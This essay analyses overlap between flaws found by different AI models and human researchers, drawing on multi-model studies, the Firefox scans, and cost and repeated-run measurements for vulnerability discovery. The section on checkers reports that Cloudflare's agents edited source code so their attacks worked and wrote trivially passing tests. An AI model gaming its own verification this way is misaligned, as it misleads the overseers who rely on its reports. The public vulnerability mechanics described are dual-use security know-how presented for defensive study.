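RAND's 6 per cent depends on how much people search as well as on how many flaws there are, so it doesn't by itself show that software contains an almost endless supply of flaws. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, all equally easy to find, and public researchers find 60 of them in a year. They will find about 6 per cent of whatever an attacker holds. The rate would be the same if the program had 100,000 flaws and they found 6,000. To tell these cases apart, we need to know how many flaws the public researchers found in total, which is why capture–recapture uses the size of both catches as well as their overlap.

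If the rate is low because few people are searching, more searching should raise it. An attacker who loses 5.76 per cent of its flaws in a year keeps 94.24 per cent. With ten times as much independent searching by equally skilled people, the attacker would keep 0.9424^10, or about 55 per cent. With fifty times as much, it would keep about 5 per cent. These estimates are optimistic for the defenders because they assume that every flaw is equally easy for them to find.

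Some of the human evidence does suggest that few people were looking. Heartbleed sat in OpenSSL's code for more than two years, and then two groups found it at nearly the same time. This would be a strange coincidence if people had been searching that code steadily, but not if hardly anyone had looked before. Herr and colleagues found no duplicates for 2009, when Chrome was new, and thought this might be because few people were studying it yet. Ablon and Bogart also suspect that some flaws last a long time because researchers have moved on to other kinds of flaw.

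They offer two other explanations for the low rate: flaws may be plentiful, or very hard to find. If they are very hard to find, fifty times the effort could find fewer than hoped. If BUSBY's flaws had differed greatly in difficulty, we would expect outsiders to have found the easy ones early and then slowed down. The data shows only a slight slowdown. With a constant risk and an average life of 6.9 years, a quarter of the exploits should have died within about 2.0 years, but it took 1.5. However, better tools could have hidden a slowdown, and the data ends too soon to show whether some of the survivors would have stayed secret for good.

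### Would AI searchers collide more often?

AI agents can put in the effort that people couldn't, even on dull files that no bounty hunter would open. That alone should increase the overlap between the flaws that independent searchers find, as Chauvin expects.

AI models also learn from much of the same public code and many of the same published bug reports, so they may have learned to suspect the same mistakes. If an attacker and a defender use the same harness, it will send both models to the same files first. Similarly, Ablon and Bogart say that human researchers who use the same techniques could often find the same flaws, even deeply buried ones. Herr and colleagues add that attackers are likely to get an openly available fuzzer too.

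But an attacker who wants to keep using the flaws it has found will try to keep others from finding them. One researcher advised exploit developers to look at the parts of a program that are "the most annoying" to read. Another told RAND that the patterns they search for were one of their two most valuable secrets, because once someone else knows a pattern, a single patch can make a whole set of exploits useless. An AI attacker could also keep its harness and search patterns secret.

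The human data is least useful for judging the effect of a difference in skill. BUSBY's researchers were probably better than the average bounty hunter, but human experts could find every flaw in its stockpile. If a leading model can find flaws that no near-peer model would recognise in any number of runs, these records contain nothing like them, and we can't use the human rates to estimate how many there are.

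## How much do the flaws found by different AI models overlap?

In 2026 researchers began running several AI models on the same code and comparing the flaws each one found. Unlike the human records, these comparisons include searchers that clearly differ in strength. Models of similar strength each found many flaws that the others missed. When researchers compared a model with its predecessor, the newer model found nearly all the flaws the older one had found, and many more.

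### Twenty-four models on one program

The broadest comparison comes from Galea Curmi and Wilde, who searched for flaws in a program that passes requests from other software to AI providers. They call the program Conduit to hide its identity. Its source code is public, but nobody had published its flaws, so the models couldn't have memorised them. They ran each of 24 combinations of a model and a harness twice over about 150 files. They counted a report only if the model that wrote it confirmed it in a fresh session, a model from another family confirmed it after reading the code, and a demonstration triggered the flaw on a local copy.

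This left 265 different security flaws and 511 ordinary bugs. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did best, with 160 of the 265 security flaws in its two runs, or 60.4 per cent. There were 38 flaws (14.3 per cent) that only one model found. Some of the results:

| Model | Flaws per run (average) | Flaws found in either run | Share of the 265 | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 121 | 160 | 60% | $0.87 |
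| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 130 | 49% | $0.11 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 96 | 130 | 49% | $0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | 120 | 45% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 | 111 | 42% | $1.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | 105 | 40% | $1.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.5 | 68 | 26% | $1.17 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21 | 23 | 9% | $0.01 |

GLM-5.3 found more flaws than any other model, but if Conduit's developers had used only GLM-5.3 and fixed everything it found, 105 of the known flaws would have remained. Only 38 flaws were found by just one model, so at least 67 of those 105 were each found by two or more other models.

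Defenders who use many models do far better. If an attacker has one of the 24 models and the defenders have the other 23, the attacker's residual flaws are the ones that only its model found. Across all 24 possible attackers, these add up to 38, an average of about 1.6 each.

Even the same model finds different flaws from one run to the next. GLM-5.3 found 127 flaws in its first run and 115 in its second, with 82 in common. If defenders had the results of the first run and an attacker had those of the second, the attacker would know of 33 flaws that the defenders had missed. Capture–recapture on these two runs estimates a total of 178 flaws, but the 24 models together found 265, so the estimate is too low.

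More expensive models did not reliably find more flaws. GPT-5.6 Luna found more per run than GPT-5.6 Sol at about an eighth of the cost per flaw, and Qwen 3.8, a fairly small model, beat Opus 5. Opus 4.8 found 35 and 64 flaws in its two runs, fewer than the older Opus 4.6's average of 65, but with runs that far apart, much of the difference may be luck. These results don't prove that cheap models are as good at finding flaws in general. Many of Conduit's flaws are ways around its own usage rules, or let an outsider make the server send requests to an address they choose. Finding a memory error deep inside a browser would probably separate strong models from weak ones more sharply.

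Models sometimes found a real flaw and then rejected it when checking their own work. Galea Curmi and Wilde re-examined the reports that 12 of the models had rejected in this way. Of 1,232 rejected reports, 680 described real defects. Many of these repeated a defect that the model had kept in another report, but the models still lost about a tenth of the real defects they found in these runs. GPT-5.6 Sol lost under 2 per cent, and one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro lost over 20 per cent.

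The study is limited to one program, and the models didn't all run in the same harness, so the table compares combinations of model and harness. Every model received the same candidate files, so the study missed any flaws in files that the first filter skipped, and the models probably look more alike than they are. AI models also did much of the work of deciding which reports described the same flaw. Wrongly merging two flaws would make the overlap look too high, and wrongly splitting one would make it look too low. Conduit's maintainers may not regard all 265 as flaws, because protections outside the code, such as a firewall, could stop attackers from exploiting some of them.

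### How much difference the harness makes

Galea Curmi and Wilde also tested how much the instructions and tools around a model matter, using four models of very different strength. One set-up used a short prompt that asked the model to review the code for security vulnerabilities and little else. Another used a detailed prompt with a table of common kinds of flaw and advice on avoiding false alarms. A third added a call graph, which is a map of which functions call which and where outside data comes in. The average number of security flaws per run was:

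| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and call graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 86.5 | 80 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13 | 21 | 25.5 |

Gemma gained 96 per cent from the first column to the last, GLM-5.1 38 per cent, Composer-2.5 20 per cent and GPT-5.5 nothing. Weaker models gained more. The middle column shows that most of the improvement came from the detailed prompt. When the call graph was added to that prompt, Gemma found more flaws, but the other three models found fewer.

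GLM-5.1's count may have dropped from 71.5 to 42 because it searched more in the runs with only the detailed prompt, which cost about three times as much. There were only two runs per set-up, and one model's count could change by a third from one run to the next, so only the large differences in this table are reliable.

A detailed prompt can help defenders with weaker models catch up. With the short prompt, GLM-5.1 found 38 per cent as many flaws as GPT-5.5. With the detailed prompt, it found 83 per cent as many, and Composer-2.5 overtook GPT-5.5. A stronger attacker has less to gain from a better prompt if it already finds most of the flaws it can with a short one.

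Galea Curmi and Wilde also ran a small test on other software, giving the four models 21 C and C++ files, each with a known flaw. Here too, the models found more flaws with the call graph: Composer-2.5 went from 17 to 19, GPT-5.5 from 14 to 15, GLM-5.1 from 8 to 10 and Gemma from 4 to 5. These flaws were already public, so the models may have seen some in training.

The harness also changed which flaws the models found. When given a call graph, which maps the functions that call each other, they reported fewer passwords and keys written to log files and more flaws that let an outsider redirect the server's requests. An attacker and a defender could therefore run the same model on the same code and find different flaws if only one of them supplied a call graph.

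### A model and its successor

None of this shows how many of the flaws found by a weaker model are also found by a stronger one. The best evidence on that comes from *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They collected real changes to nine widely used programs, including Firefox, OpenSSL and the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Each change had introduced a flaw that somebody later found and fixed. There were 265 flaws, by coincidence the same number as before. Eight models each reviewed every change once, with access to the rest of the program's code but no hint about what was wrong. A separate AI judge gave credit only when a review explained the cause of the flaw.

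GPT-5.6 Sol found 148 of the flaws. Its successor, GPT-6 Sol, found 202 in the same harness and at the same reasoning effort, including 144 of those 148. It missed four, compared with the about 35 it would have missed if the two models' finds had been unrelated.

This is little help to defenders who have the older model. After one review each, an attacker with GPT-6 Sol would have 58 residual flaws, or 29 per cent of everything it had found. Luck can't explain much of this, because if it did, the older model would also have found a fair number of flaws that the newer one missed. Each model reviewed each change only once, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 58 the older model would have found on a second or a tenth attempt.

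Models of similar strength found different flaws. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and Opus 5.5 each found between 196 and 207 flaws, which is too close to rank them. Grok 4.6 had the highest score but still missed 58 flaws, 35 of which at least one other model found. Together, the four found 241 flaws, and the other four models, all clearly weaker, added one more.

Models of similar capability find flaws that the others miss, while a clearly weaker model finds very little that the strong ones haven't already found. *ExploitGym* (2026), a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, has a similar result. Of the 61 attacks that the other models managed, the two strongest together managed 57. *AI Models Differ in the Vulnerabilities They Find!*, a note from Japan's AI safety institute, gives a small example of models finding different flaws. Three generally available models reported 15, 13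 and 13 issues in one program, and the lists only partly matched. But each model searched only once, and one of them split similar problems into several entries.

Yang and colleagues' test is easier than a real search in one way, because the model receives the code change that caused the flaw and doesn't have to find it among millions of lines. The test also contains only flaws that somebody eventually found, so it leaves out the undiscovered flaws that matter most for a very strong attacker.

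### One model, two kinds of search

Even with the same model, two searches can find different flaws if they look in different places. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment on 15 open-source projects. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a virtual machine each, and a shared forum where they could coordinate and review each other's finds. Another agent decided which finds were real and new. The group found 266 flaws with Mythos Preview and 41 with Opus 4.8. Anthropic also tried its usual method, in which agents work independently, each searching an assigned part of the code. With Mythos Preview, this method found 21 flaws, 12 of which the cooperating agents also found.

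The cooperating agents found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, but most of that gap comes from differences in how many tokens (the word fragments a model produces) they used and where they searched. The cooperating agents used 27 million tokens, and the independent ones used 6.5 million. The cooperating agents found flaws at a roughly steady rate, so they would have found about 64 with 6.5 million tokens. Anthropic had also told the independent agents to look in the core directories, and about half of the cooperating agents' finds were outside them. That leaves about 32 flaws for the cooperating agents and 21 for the independent ones, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in the core code.

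The gap between the two models is harder to correct because Anthropic gives a token total only for Mythos Preview and doesn't say how many of Opus 4.8's 41 flaws were among the 266. Still, both groups had the same prompt and projects, and a more than sixfold difference is too big to be luck. The agents also wrote their own tools and specialised as they worked, so a stronger model may have built itself a better harness.

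The counts for the core directories are just good enough to try a capture–recapture estimate. The independent agents found 21 flaws there, assuming they stayed in their assigned directories, and the cooperating agents found about 133. Twelve flaws were found by both groups, so the estimated total is 21 × 133 / 12, or about 233. Together the two searches found about 142 different flaws, which would leave about 90 that neither found.

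This estimate is very rough. With an overlap of only 12 flaws, chance alone would allow a total between about 170 and 390. The method also underestimates the total if both searches mostly found easy flaws, and overestimates it if each tended to find different kinds. The figure also combines 15 projects that may have little in common.

Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary, but the size of each search matters as much as the method. If defenders had run the cooperating agents and an attacker the independent ones, both using the same model, the defenders would have caught 12 of the attacker's 21 flaws, or 57 per cent. If they had swapped methods, the defenders would have caught 12 of the attacker's 266, or less than 5 per cent. To find all the flaws an attacker would find, a defender has to search at least as widely.

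### Firefox: 22 flaws, then 271

The difference between models seems even bigger in the two scans of Firefox. After a scan with Opus 4.6, Mozilla fixed 22 flaws in Firefox 148. In Firefox 150, it fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. It rated 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

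The twelvefold difference between Mythos Preview's results and Opus 4.6's can't be attributed to the model alone, because much else had changed. In February, Anthropic sent Mozilla a set of reports. Mozilla fixed the reported flaws and then built its own harness, which its engineers first used with Opus 4.6 to look for ways out of the sandbox. They watched the early runs live and adjusted the prompts, then spread the work over many machines, assigning each job a particular file. By the time Mythos Preview arrived, Mozilla had already worked out where to look and how to sort the reports.

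The amount of human work changed too. More than 100 people contributed code, and a flaw enters these counts only once somebody has fixed it. Opus 4.6 could also find more than the 22 flaws counted, since Mozilla says it found an impressive number of previously unknown flaws when run in the new harness.

Mozilla's figures for April, when it fixed 423 security bugs in all, give a fuller picture:

| How the flaw came to light | Fixes in April 2026 |
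|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in the same harness | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

The three figures of 37 are approximate because Mozilla says only that the 111 bugs found internally split roughly into thirds. Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 such bugs a month in 2025, and about 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026.

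Mythos Preview is credited with nearly three quarters of the flaws Mozilla fixed in April. It might also have found the rest, since credit goes to whoever reports a flaw first. We can't work out its overlap with Opus 4.6 either, because Mozilla had fixed the flaws Opus 4.6 found before Mythos Preview started. To measure the overlap, Mozilla would have to run both models in the finished harness on the same old version of Firefox. This should be fairly easy, since Mozilla says that swapping models is trivial once the harness exists.

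The Firefox scans show that a first pass with a good model can miss hundreds of flaws that a later search finds. A defender who stopped after the 22 fixes would have been badly exposed to an attacker with Mythos Preview and a harness like Mozilla's. But running Opus 4.6 with the same harness and effort would have left fewer flaws.

### Duplicate reports

Many people outside the AI companies now use AI to look for flaws in open-source software. Maintainers notice when two of them independently report the same flaw, and these duplicate reports give a rediscovery rate for AI searchers much like the one Herr and colleagues calculated for humans.

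In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a mailing-list discussion among people who handle reports of security flaws, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used program for sharing files between computers, are reported more than once. Herr and colleagues' figure for human researchers was 12.7 per cent. Bagnall's estimate is one developer's impression of one project, which is much weaker evidence than their count of 2,679 flaws, but other maintainers describe the same thing. Lang (2026), who works on encryption at the software company Red Hat, wrote that several independent groups using AI had reported the same flaw during its embargo, while maintainers were keeping it secret and preparing a fix.

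The Linux kernel's *security bugs* guidelines now require anybody who finds a bug with the help of AI to treat it as public, because such bugs tend to reach the security team from several researchers at once, "often on the same day". TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* quotes Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complaining of "enormous duplication" from people who use the same tools. Torvalds also mentions people reporting bugs that the project had fixed weeks earlier, so some of the duplicates aren't useful evidence of independent discovery.

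A company selling AI services disputed that duplicates are so common, saying in the mailing-list discussion that it had sent about a dozen reports to one large project and heard of no duplicates. Bachmeyer (2026) replied that many projects no longer answer bad AI reports, so not hearing of duplicates is weak evidence that there were none. He also argued that if two honest researchers can find a flaw with a public model, a criminal with a similar model can too, and that keeping the flaw secret while preparing a patch only loses time.

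If these maintainers are right, an attacker who relies on public models will quickly lose the use of the flaws it finds, because others will find them too. The same doesn't follow for an attacker with a stronger private model, because duplicates are mostly flaws that common tools find easily. Flaws that only a leading model can find wouldn't show up in duplicate counts.

### Shared blind spots

If all defenders use one model, they will tend to miss the same flaws. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* gives an example. The largest program in the test has path traversal flaws, which let an outsider supply a file name that leads out of the permitted folder. Claude Opus 4.6 at its high setting got the same score on this program in all five runs, and each time it missed every path traversal flaw on Snyk's list. It would probably have missed them again in more runs.

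The Claude models in this test also made the same mistakes as each other. In another program, all 25 runs reported a database attack through a function that only prints its input and never contacts a database. In the program with the file uploads, all 25 runs found what is probably a real database flaw that Snyk's scanner had missed. Snyk has a commercial interest in recommending its scanner alongside AI models, but it printed the code, so readers can check these examples.

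Anthropic saw similar behaviour outside security work. When 30 agents running the same model started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Anthropic warns that when one agent makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too. Choosing a name is very different from overlooking a flaw, but if agents running the same model also make the same choices about where to look, running more of them will uncover fewer additional flaws than their number suggests.

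Models from different companies also miss some of the same flaws. In Yang and colleagues' test, all eight models missed the same 23 of 265 flaws. If the models' misses had been independent, the expected number would be about 0.05 (the product of the eight miss rates times 265). Much of the excess must arise because some flaws are harder for every model to find, the same effect that Littlewood and colleagues described for human testers. Logic errors were harder to find than memory errors, and flaws whose cause was spread over five or more files were harder to find than those in a single file.

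In 68 per cent of misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described the wrong problem. For example, one change to the download tool curl left the program with a reference to memory that it might already have released. All eight models reported something about that file. Four reported that the program would fail to release the memory, and all three OpenAI models called the line a logic bug. A wrong report like this could still lead a careful developer to the flaw, but it could just as easily lead them to fix something else.

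Some of these misses came from the way the models searched. Yang and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 in a harness that Anthropic designed for finding flaws. Opus attempted 22 of the 23 flaws that every model had missed and found six. It also found all ten flaws that depend on the timing of two operations, while none of the eight models had found more than six of those in an ordinary harness. Running Opus this way cost about ten times as much as using the ordinary harness, and each successful report on the six previously missed flaws listed more than a dozen possible problems for somebody to check. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, found fewer flaws when it ran in OpenAI's security harness, mostly because it more often reported nothing.

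An attacker using the same model as the defenders will miss most of the flaws they miss. A different model of equal strength will find many of these, but the results for Conduit suggest that defenders can counter this by adding a second or third model of the same strength. Defenders will find it harder to make up for a stronger attacker by adding weaker models. Of the flaws that few models found, the top four models tested by Yang and colleagues each found about half, while none of the other four found more than a fifth.

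## Can many runs of a weaker model replace a stronger one?

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, several security companies tested whether cheaper models could have found the same flaws. AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, reported that all eight small models it tested spotted the best-known one. About a week later Semgrep, which sells code scanners, reported that five models, including some of the strongest public ones, couldn't find it without heavy hints. The two companies had set very different tasks, and comparing them shows where in a search repeated attempts can make up for a weaker model.

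### Small models looking at the right code

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), by AISLE's founder Stanislav Fort, describes AISLE's test, which used two flaws that Mythos Preview had found in operating systems. One is in the FreeBSD code that shares files over a network. To check a message, a function rebuilds the message's header in a 128-byte space. The fixed fields take up 32 bytes, and the function then copies the sender's credentials into the remaining 96 without checking that they fit. The credentials can be up to 400 bytes long, so an attacker can overwrite up to 304 bytes of neighbouring memory.

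Fort gave eight models this one function, told them it handled credentials from the network, and asked each a single question. The models had no tools. All eight found the overflow. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The OpenBSD flaw is much harder to see. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Carlini and colleagues explain that OpenBSD checks the end of each reported stretch but not the start, which is usually harmless. If one report both deletes the only gap in the list and adds a new one, however, OpenBSD writes through an empty pointer and the machine crashes. This requires the stretch to start both below the gap and above the highest byte already acknowledged. An attacker can meet both conditions, though they seem contradictory, by choosing a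 start about two billion bytes away. OpenBSD compares positions by subtracting one 32-bit number from another, and at that distance the result flips its sign. To recognise the flaw, a model has to connect the missing check, the sign flip and the empty pointer.

Only one of the eight models, GPT-OSS-120b, explained the whole chain, and Fort graded it A+. Kimi K2 got an A− for a partial explanation. DeepSeek R1 considered the sign flip but dismissed it. Qwen3 32B, which had analysed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, called the OpenBSD code robust and got an F. Fort acknowledges his prompts often contained hints, such as advice to consider "wraparound behavior", meaning the sign flip. He regards the results as an upper bound on how well these models would do when searching a whole program.

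After a reader objected that one of the models also reported the FreeBSD flaw in the corrected code, Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. They found the flaw in the faulty version every time, but also reported it in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected version. Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-20b made this mistake in all three runs. The reason given was usually that the length might be negative, which is impossible because the program stores it as an unsigned number. A model that reports a flaw whether or not it is there hasn't really detected anything, so the eight out of eight result is less impressive than it sounds.

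### Whole files and pieces of files

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) made the task harder by giving models the entire file and asking them to find the vulnerability. It then repeated the test with only the faulty function. Each model had eight tries at each version:

| Model | FreeBSD, whole file: mentioned the right function | FreeBSD, function only: reported the right kind of flaw | OpenBSD, whole file: mentioned the right function | OpenBSD, function only: named all three parts |
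|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 3 or 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 | 7 | 8 | 1 |

The whole-file columns use a lenient count, which includes answers that mentioned the right function only after reporting another bug. The right function was the main finding in just 3 of the 80 whole-file runs. In one of its two complete OpenBSD answers, DeepSeek listed all three parts and then concluded that the code was safe.

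For FreeBSD, most of the difficulty was knowing where to look. Gemini never mentioned the faulty function when given the whole file, but reported the right kind of flaw every time when given only the function. For OpenBSD, narrowing the search helped much less, since most answers still left out the sign flip, the step AISLE's hint had pointed to.

Semgrep's FreeBSD scores are hard to compare with AISLE's. Semgrep required the size of the overflow for full marks, which no answer received, and gave partial credit for a rounding problem that other testers treat as minor. Semgrep's claim that no model could find these flaws without "extremely revealing hints" is too strong for FreeBSD, unless the choice of function counts as such a hint.

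A third company, which also sells AI security tools, let the models narrow the search themselves. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* first had a model plan how to divide a file into pieces, then started a separate agent on each piece. The FreeBSD file came to 42 pieces. Each agent could read other files to check its suspicions, but people had chosen the file. Vidoc Security ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 three times each on five of Mythos Preview's published cases:

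| Program | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Botan (encryption library) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| FFmpeg | partial | partial |
| wolfSSL (encryption library) | partial | partial |

Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs and found it in all three of Vidoc Security's. If its success rate had been the same in both tests, these results would have had less than a 0.2 per cent chance of occurring, whatever that rate was. Unless the two companies scored the runs very differently, Vidoc's better harness caused the higher success rate. A defender who only repeated Semgrep's prompt could have wrongly concluded that Opus 4.6 could not find the flaw.

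Vidoc Security published no false-alarm rate, though, so we don't know how many wrong reports came from the other pieces of each file.

### Reading every file with a cheap model

AISLE answered the criticism about hints with a second experiment. Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes a deliberately simple scanner that sends every file in a program through the same steps:

1. A cheap model writes a briefing on the file, such as where outside data enters and which memory areas have a fixed size.
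2. A second request uses the briefing to look for flaws.
3. The model reviews each suspected flaw several times. It can search the rest of the code for evidence but can't run the program.

The scanner reads every file, so it doesn't have to choose promising ones. Fort ran it on the FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, using GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of reports passed review. His team looked closely at the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and sent several to the developers, who confirmed some as real bugs. One report under investigation concerned a memory error that seems to have been in the network code for 26 years.

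When Fort ran the scanner on the file containing the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found, GPT-5.4 nano detected the flaw in two of three runs and never flagged the corrected version in three runs. GPT-OSS-20b had the same results. When Fort asked it a single question earlier, it had detected the flaw all three times but also wrongly flagged the corrected code all three times. Fort also ran the scanner on the OpenBSD kernel and reported several possible bugs, but he doesn't claim that it found the sign-flip flaw.

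In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security researcher clearbluejar repeated the FreeBSD experiment on about 50 files with two models that run on a home computer. Both seemed to fail at first. Gemma-4-31B invented a length check that isn't in the code and judged the copy safe. GPT-OSS-20b flagged the flaw but confirmed it in only one of three review rounds, so the scanner dropped the report. Gemma then found the flaw in all 17 further runs on the file. When the review was repeated, GPT-OSS-20b kept the report in 11 of 14 tries.

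False alarms were a bigger problem. Gemma's first run produced 30 reports that passed review. clearbluejar checked all of them against the source code and found that only one described a real defect, which wasn't the flaw in question. Asking the same model to check whether an attacker could reach the code cut the 30 reports to 5. In a separate test, this step kept the correct report on the FreeBSD flaw all five times.

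Finding a flaw involves choosing where to look, recognising what is wrong, and rejecting false alarms. Running a model many times helps most with recognition, because a model that misses a flaw once may spot it the next time. It helps with choosing where to look only if the runs cover different code. It does little to remove false alarms when a model keeps making the same mistake, as Kimi K2 did on the corrected FreeBSD code. Each extra run can also add new false alarms.

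AISLE later replied to its critics by pointing to its record on real software. In *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, Fort credits three of the eight security advisories that FreeBSD published in April 2026 to AISLE and three to Carlini using Claude. This is decent evidence that a good harness can compete with a stronger model. It isn't evidence about small models run many times, because AISLE's main system uses a range of models and one of its security researchers worked on the finds. The count also treats easy and hard flaws as equal.

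### How finds grow with the number of runs

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) provides the standard measurements of repeated attempts, and defines coverage as the share of problems that a model solves at least once. One model fixed 15.9 per cent of a set of real programming problems on the first try and 56 per cent within 250 tries, compared with 43 per cent for the best system of the time with a single try. A small model's coverage of competition problems rose from 0.02 per cent with one try to 7.1 per cent with 10,000. But eight models from another family solved none of those competition problems in 10,000 tries. The models are old, but the results fit the residual formula, in which extra runs are useless if p is zero.

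The security company Hacktron tested eight models on two real flaws in oauth2-proxy, a program that checks logins for websites. Its researchers had recently discovered the flaws, A and B, which both let an attacker get past the login. Hacktron ran each model up to ten times and counted how often the models reported them.

The table shows results for seven of the models. The last three columns estimate what it would take to have at least a 90 per cent chance of finding each flaw, if the measured rates are right:

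| Model | Found A | Found B | Cost per run | Runs needed | Total cost | Reports to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | $79 | 2 | $158 | 520 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | $55 | 2 | $110 | 780 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | $12 | 5 | $60 | 150 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | $10 | 3 | $30 | 1,470 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | $2.80 | 22 | $62 | 1,720 |
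| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | $7.30 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $3.70 | 1 | $3.70 | 264 |

Cheap models look good here. Three runs of GPT-5.4 mini cost about a fifth as much as two runs of Opus 4.6. Flash Lite did best, though Hacktron suspects it accidentally tuned its prompts to that model by using it so much in development. Haiku never found flaw A, so we can't tell from the table how many runs it would need, or whether any number would be enough.

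The estimates are very uncertain because there were so few runs. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate of about 0.3 to 45 per cent, so GPT-5.4 nano might need anywhere from 4 to 900 runs. Both flaws are also in a fairly small program, and Hacktron expects browsers and operating system kernels to need stronger models.

Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, has used AI to search well over a hundred of its own code repositories for bugs. According to its *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), one run of the original prompt found only about half the bugs that several runs found, and mostly the simpler ones. Further runs still find new bugs. Cloudflare uses leading models for this, so even a strong model should search more than once.

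### Why many guesses need a checker

If a model makes a thousand guesses about where a program is broken and one is right, the defender gains nothing until somebody can tell which one. *Large Language Monkeys* measured this problem on mathematics questions. As the number of tries per question increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. But when the researchers chose the final answer by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers, the largest improvement in the share of correct final answers was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

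A majority vote works badly when most reviews get the answer wrong. If a model recognises a flaw in one review out of three on average, at least two of three reviews will accept it only 26 per cent of the time, but at least one will accept it 70 per cent of the time. In clearbluejar's first test, the vote rejected GPT-OSS-20b's report on the FreeBSD flaw for this reason. A defender could keep every report that any review accepts, but that lets in more false alarms.

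AddressSanitizer, the tool that detects forbidden memory access, can check a model's guesses about memory errors, so a wrong guess takes some computing time but no human attention. Because this check is so reliable, a model can be wrong 999 times out of 1,000 and still be useful. Carlini and colleagues used the check on 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox, and Mozilla confirmed every one.

But many serious flaws don't cause a crash. The Botan library, for example, could trust a forged certificate if its name and key identifier matched those of a trusted one, and the program would keep running normally. To test for this flaw, somebody has to know that Botan should reject the certificate and write that expectation into the test.

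The wolfSSL library didn't check whether the hash method used to verify a signature was suitable for the type of key. In the Vidoc Security run that came closest to finding this flaw, the model noticed a missing check in the right function but thought the danger was a hash of the wrong length. A developer who fixed only the length problem would have left the real flaw open.

Whether something is a flaw can depend on how people use the program. In flaw A, oauth2-proxy answers "OK" to requests that look like routine health checks. This is harmless if oauth2-proxy stands alone. In another common arrangement, a separate web server asks oauth2-proxy whether a visitor has logged in and treats "OK" as a yes, so an attacker can get in by imitating a health check. Hacktron compared a prompt that led to the flaw with one that didn't, and only the successful one mentioned this second arrangement. More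 runs of the unsuccessful prompt would probably not have found the flaw.

Cloudflare requires a working demonstration for every kind of flaw and treats a report without one as fake. But its agents have edited the source code to make their own attacks work, and have written tests that prove something trivial, such as that a command for running programs runs programs. So Cloudflare tests each demonstration on the untouched code, and the searching agent must first state who the attacker is and what boundary the attack crosses. A separate agent, which can't report flaws of its own, then tries to disprove the finding. A different model later judges the findings that remain.

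Semgrep points out that a strict rule like this also throws out some real flaws, because a model may recognise a flaw but be unable to demonstrate it. Sometimes the harness lacks the tools the model needs. Cloudflare lets its agents request missing tools, and one asked for a FreeBSD virtual machine to finish its demonstration. A weaker model probably loses more real flaws under such a rule, since it has to write a working test as well as recognise the problem.

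### What a find costs

Carlini and colleagues' thousand or so runs over OpenBSD cost under $20,000, or at most about $20 each on average. The run that found the flaw with the sign flip cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. The search also produced several dozen other finds, so neither $50 nor $20,000 is really the cost of finding this flaw. It is therefore unfair to compare the cost of running a cheap model on the right file with the cost of Anthropic's whole search.

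Fort spent under $100 on his scans of the FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels and all his tests of the scanner. Vidoc Security's method costs up to $30 a file. At that maximum, the 35,000 files Fort scanned would cost about $1 million. A defender can afford to scan every file with a very cheap model, but one who wants Opus 4.6 to divide up and study each file will have to choose files carefully.

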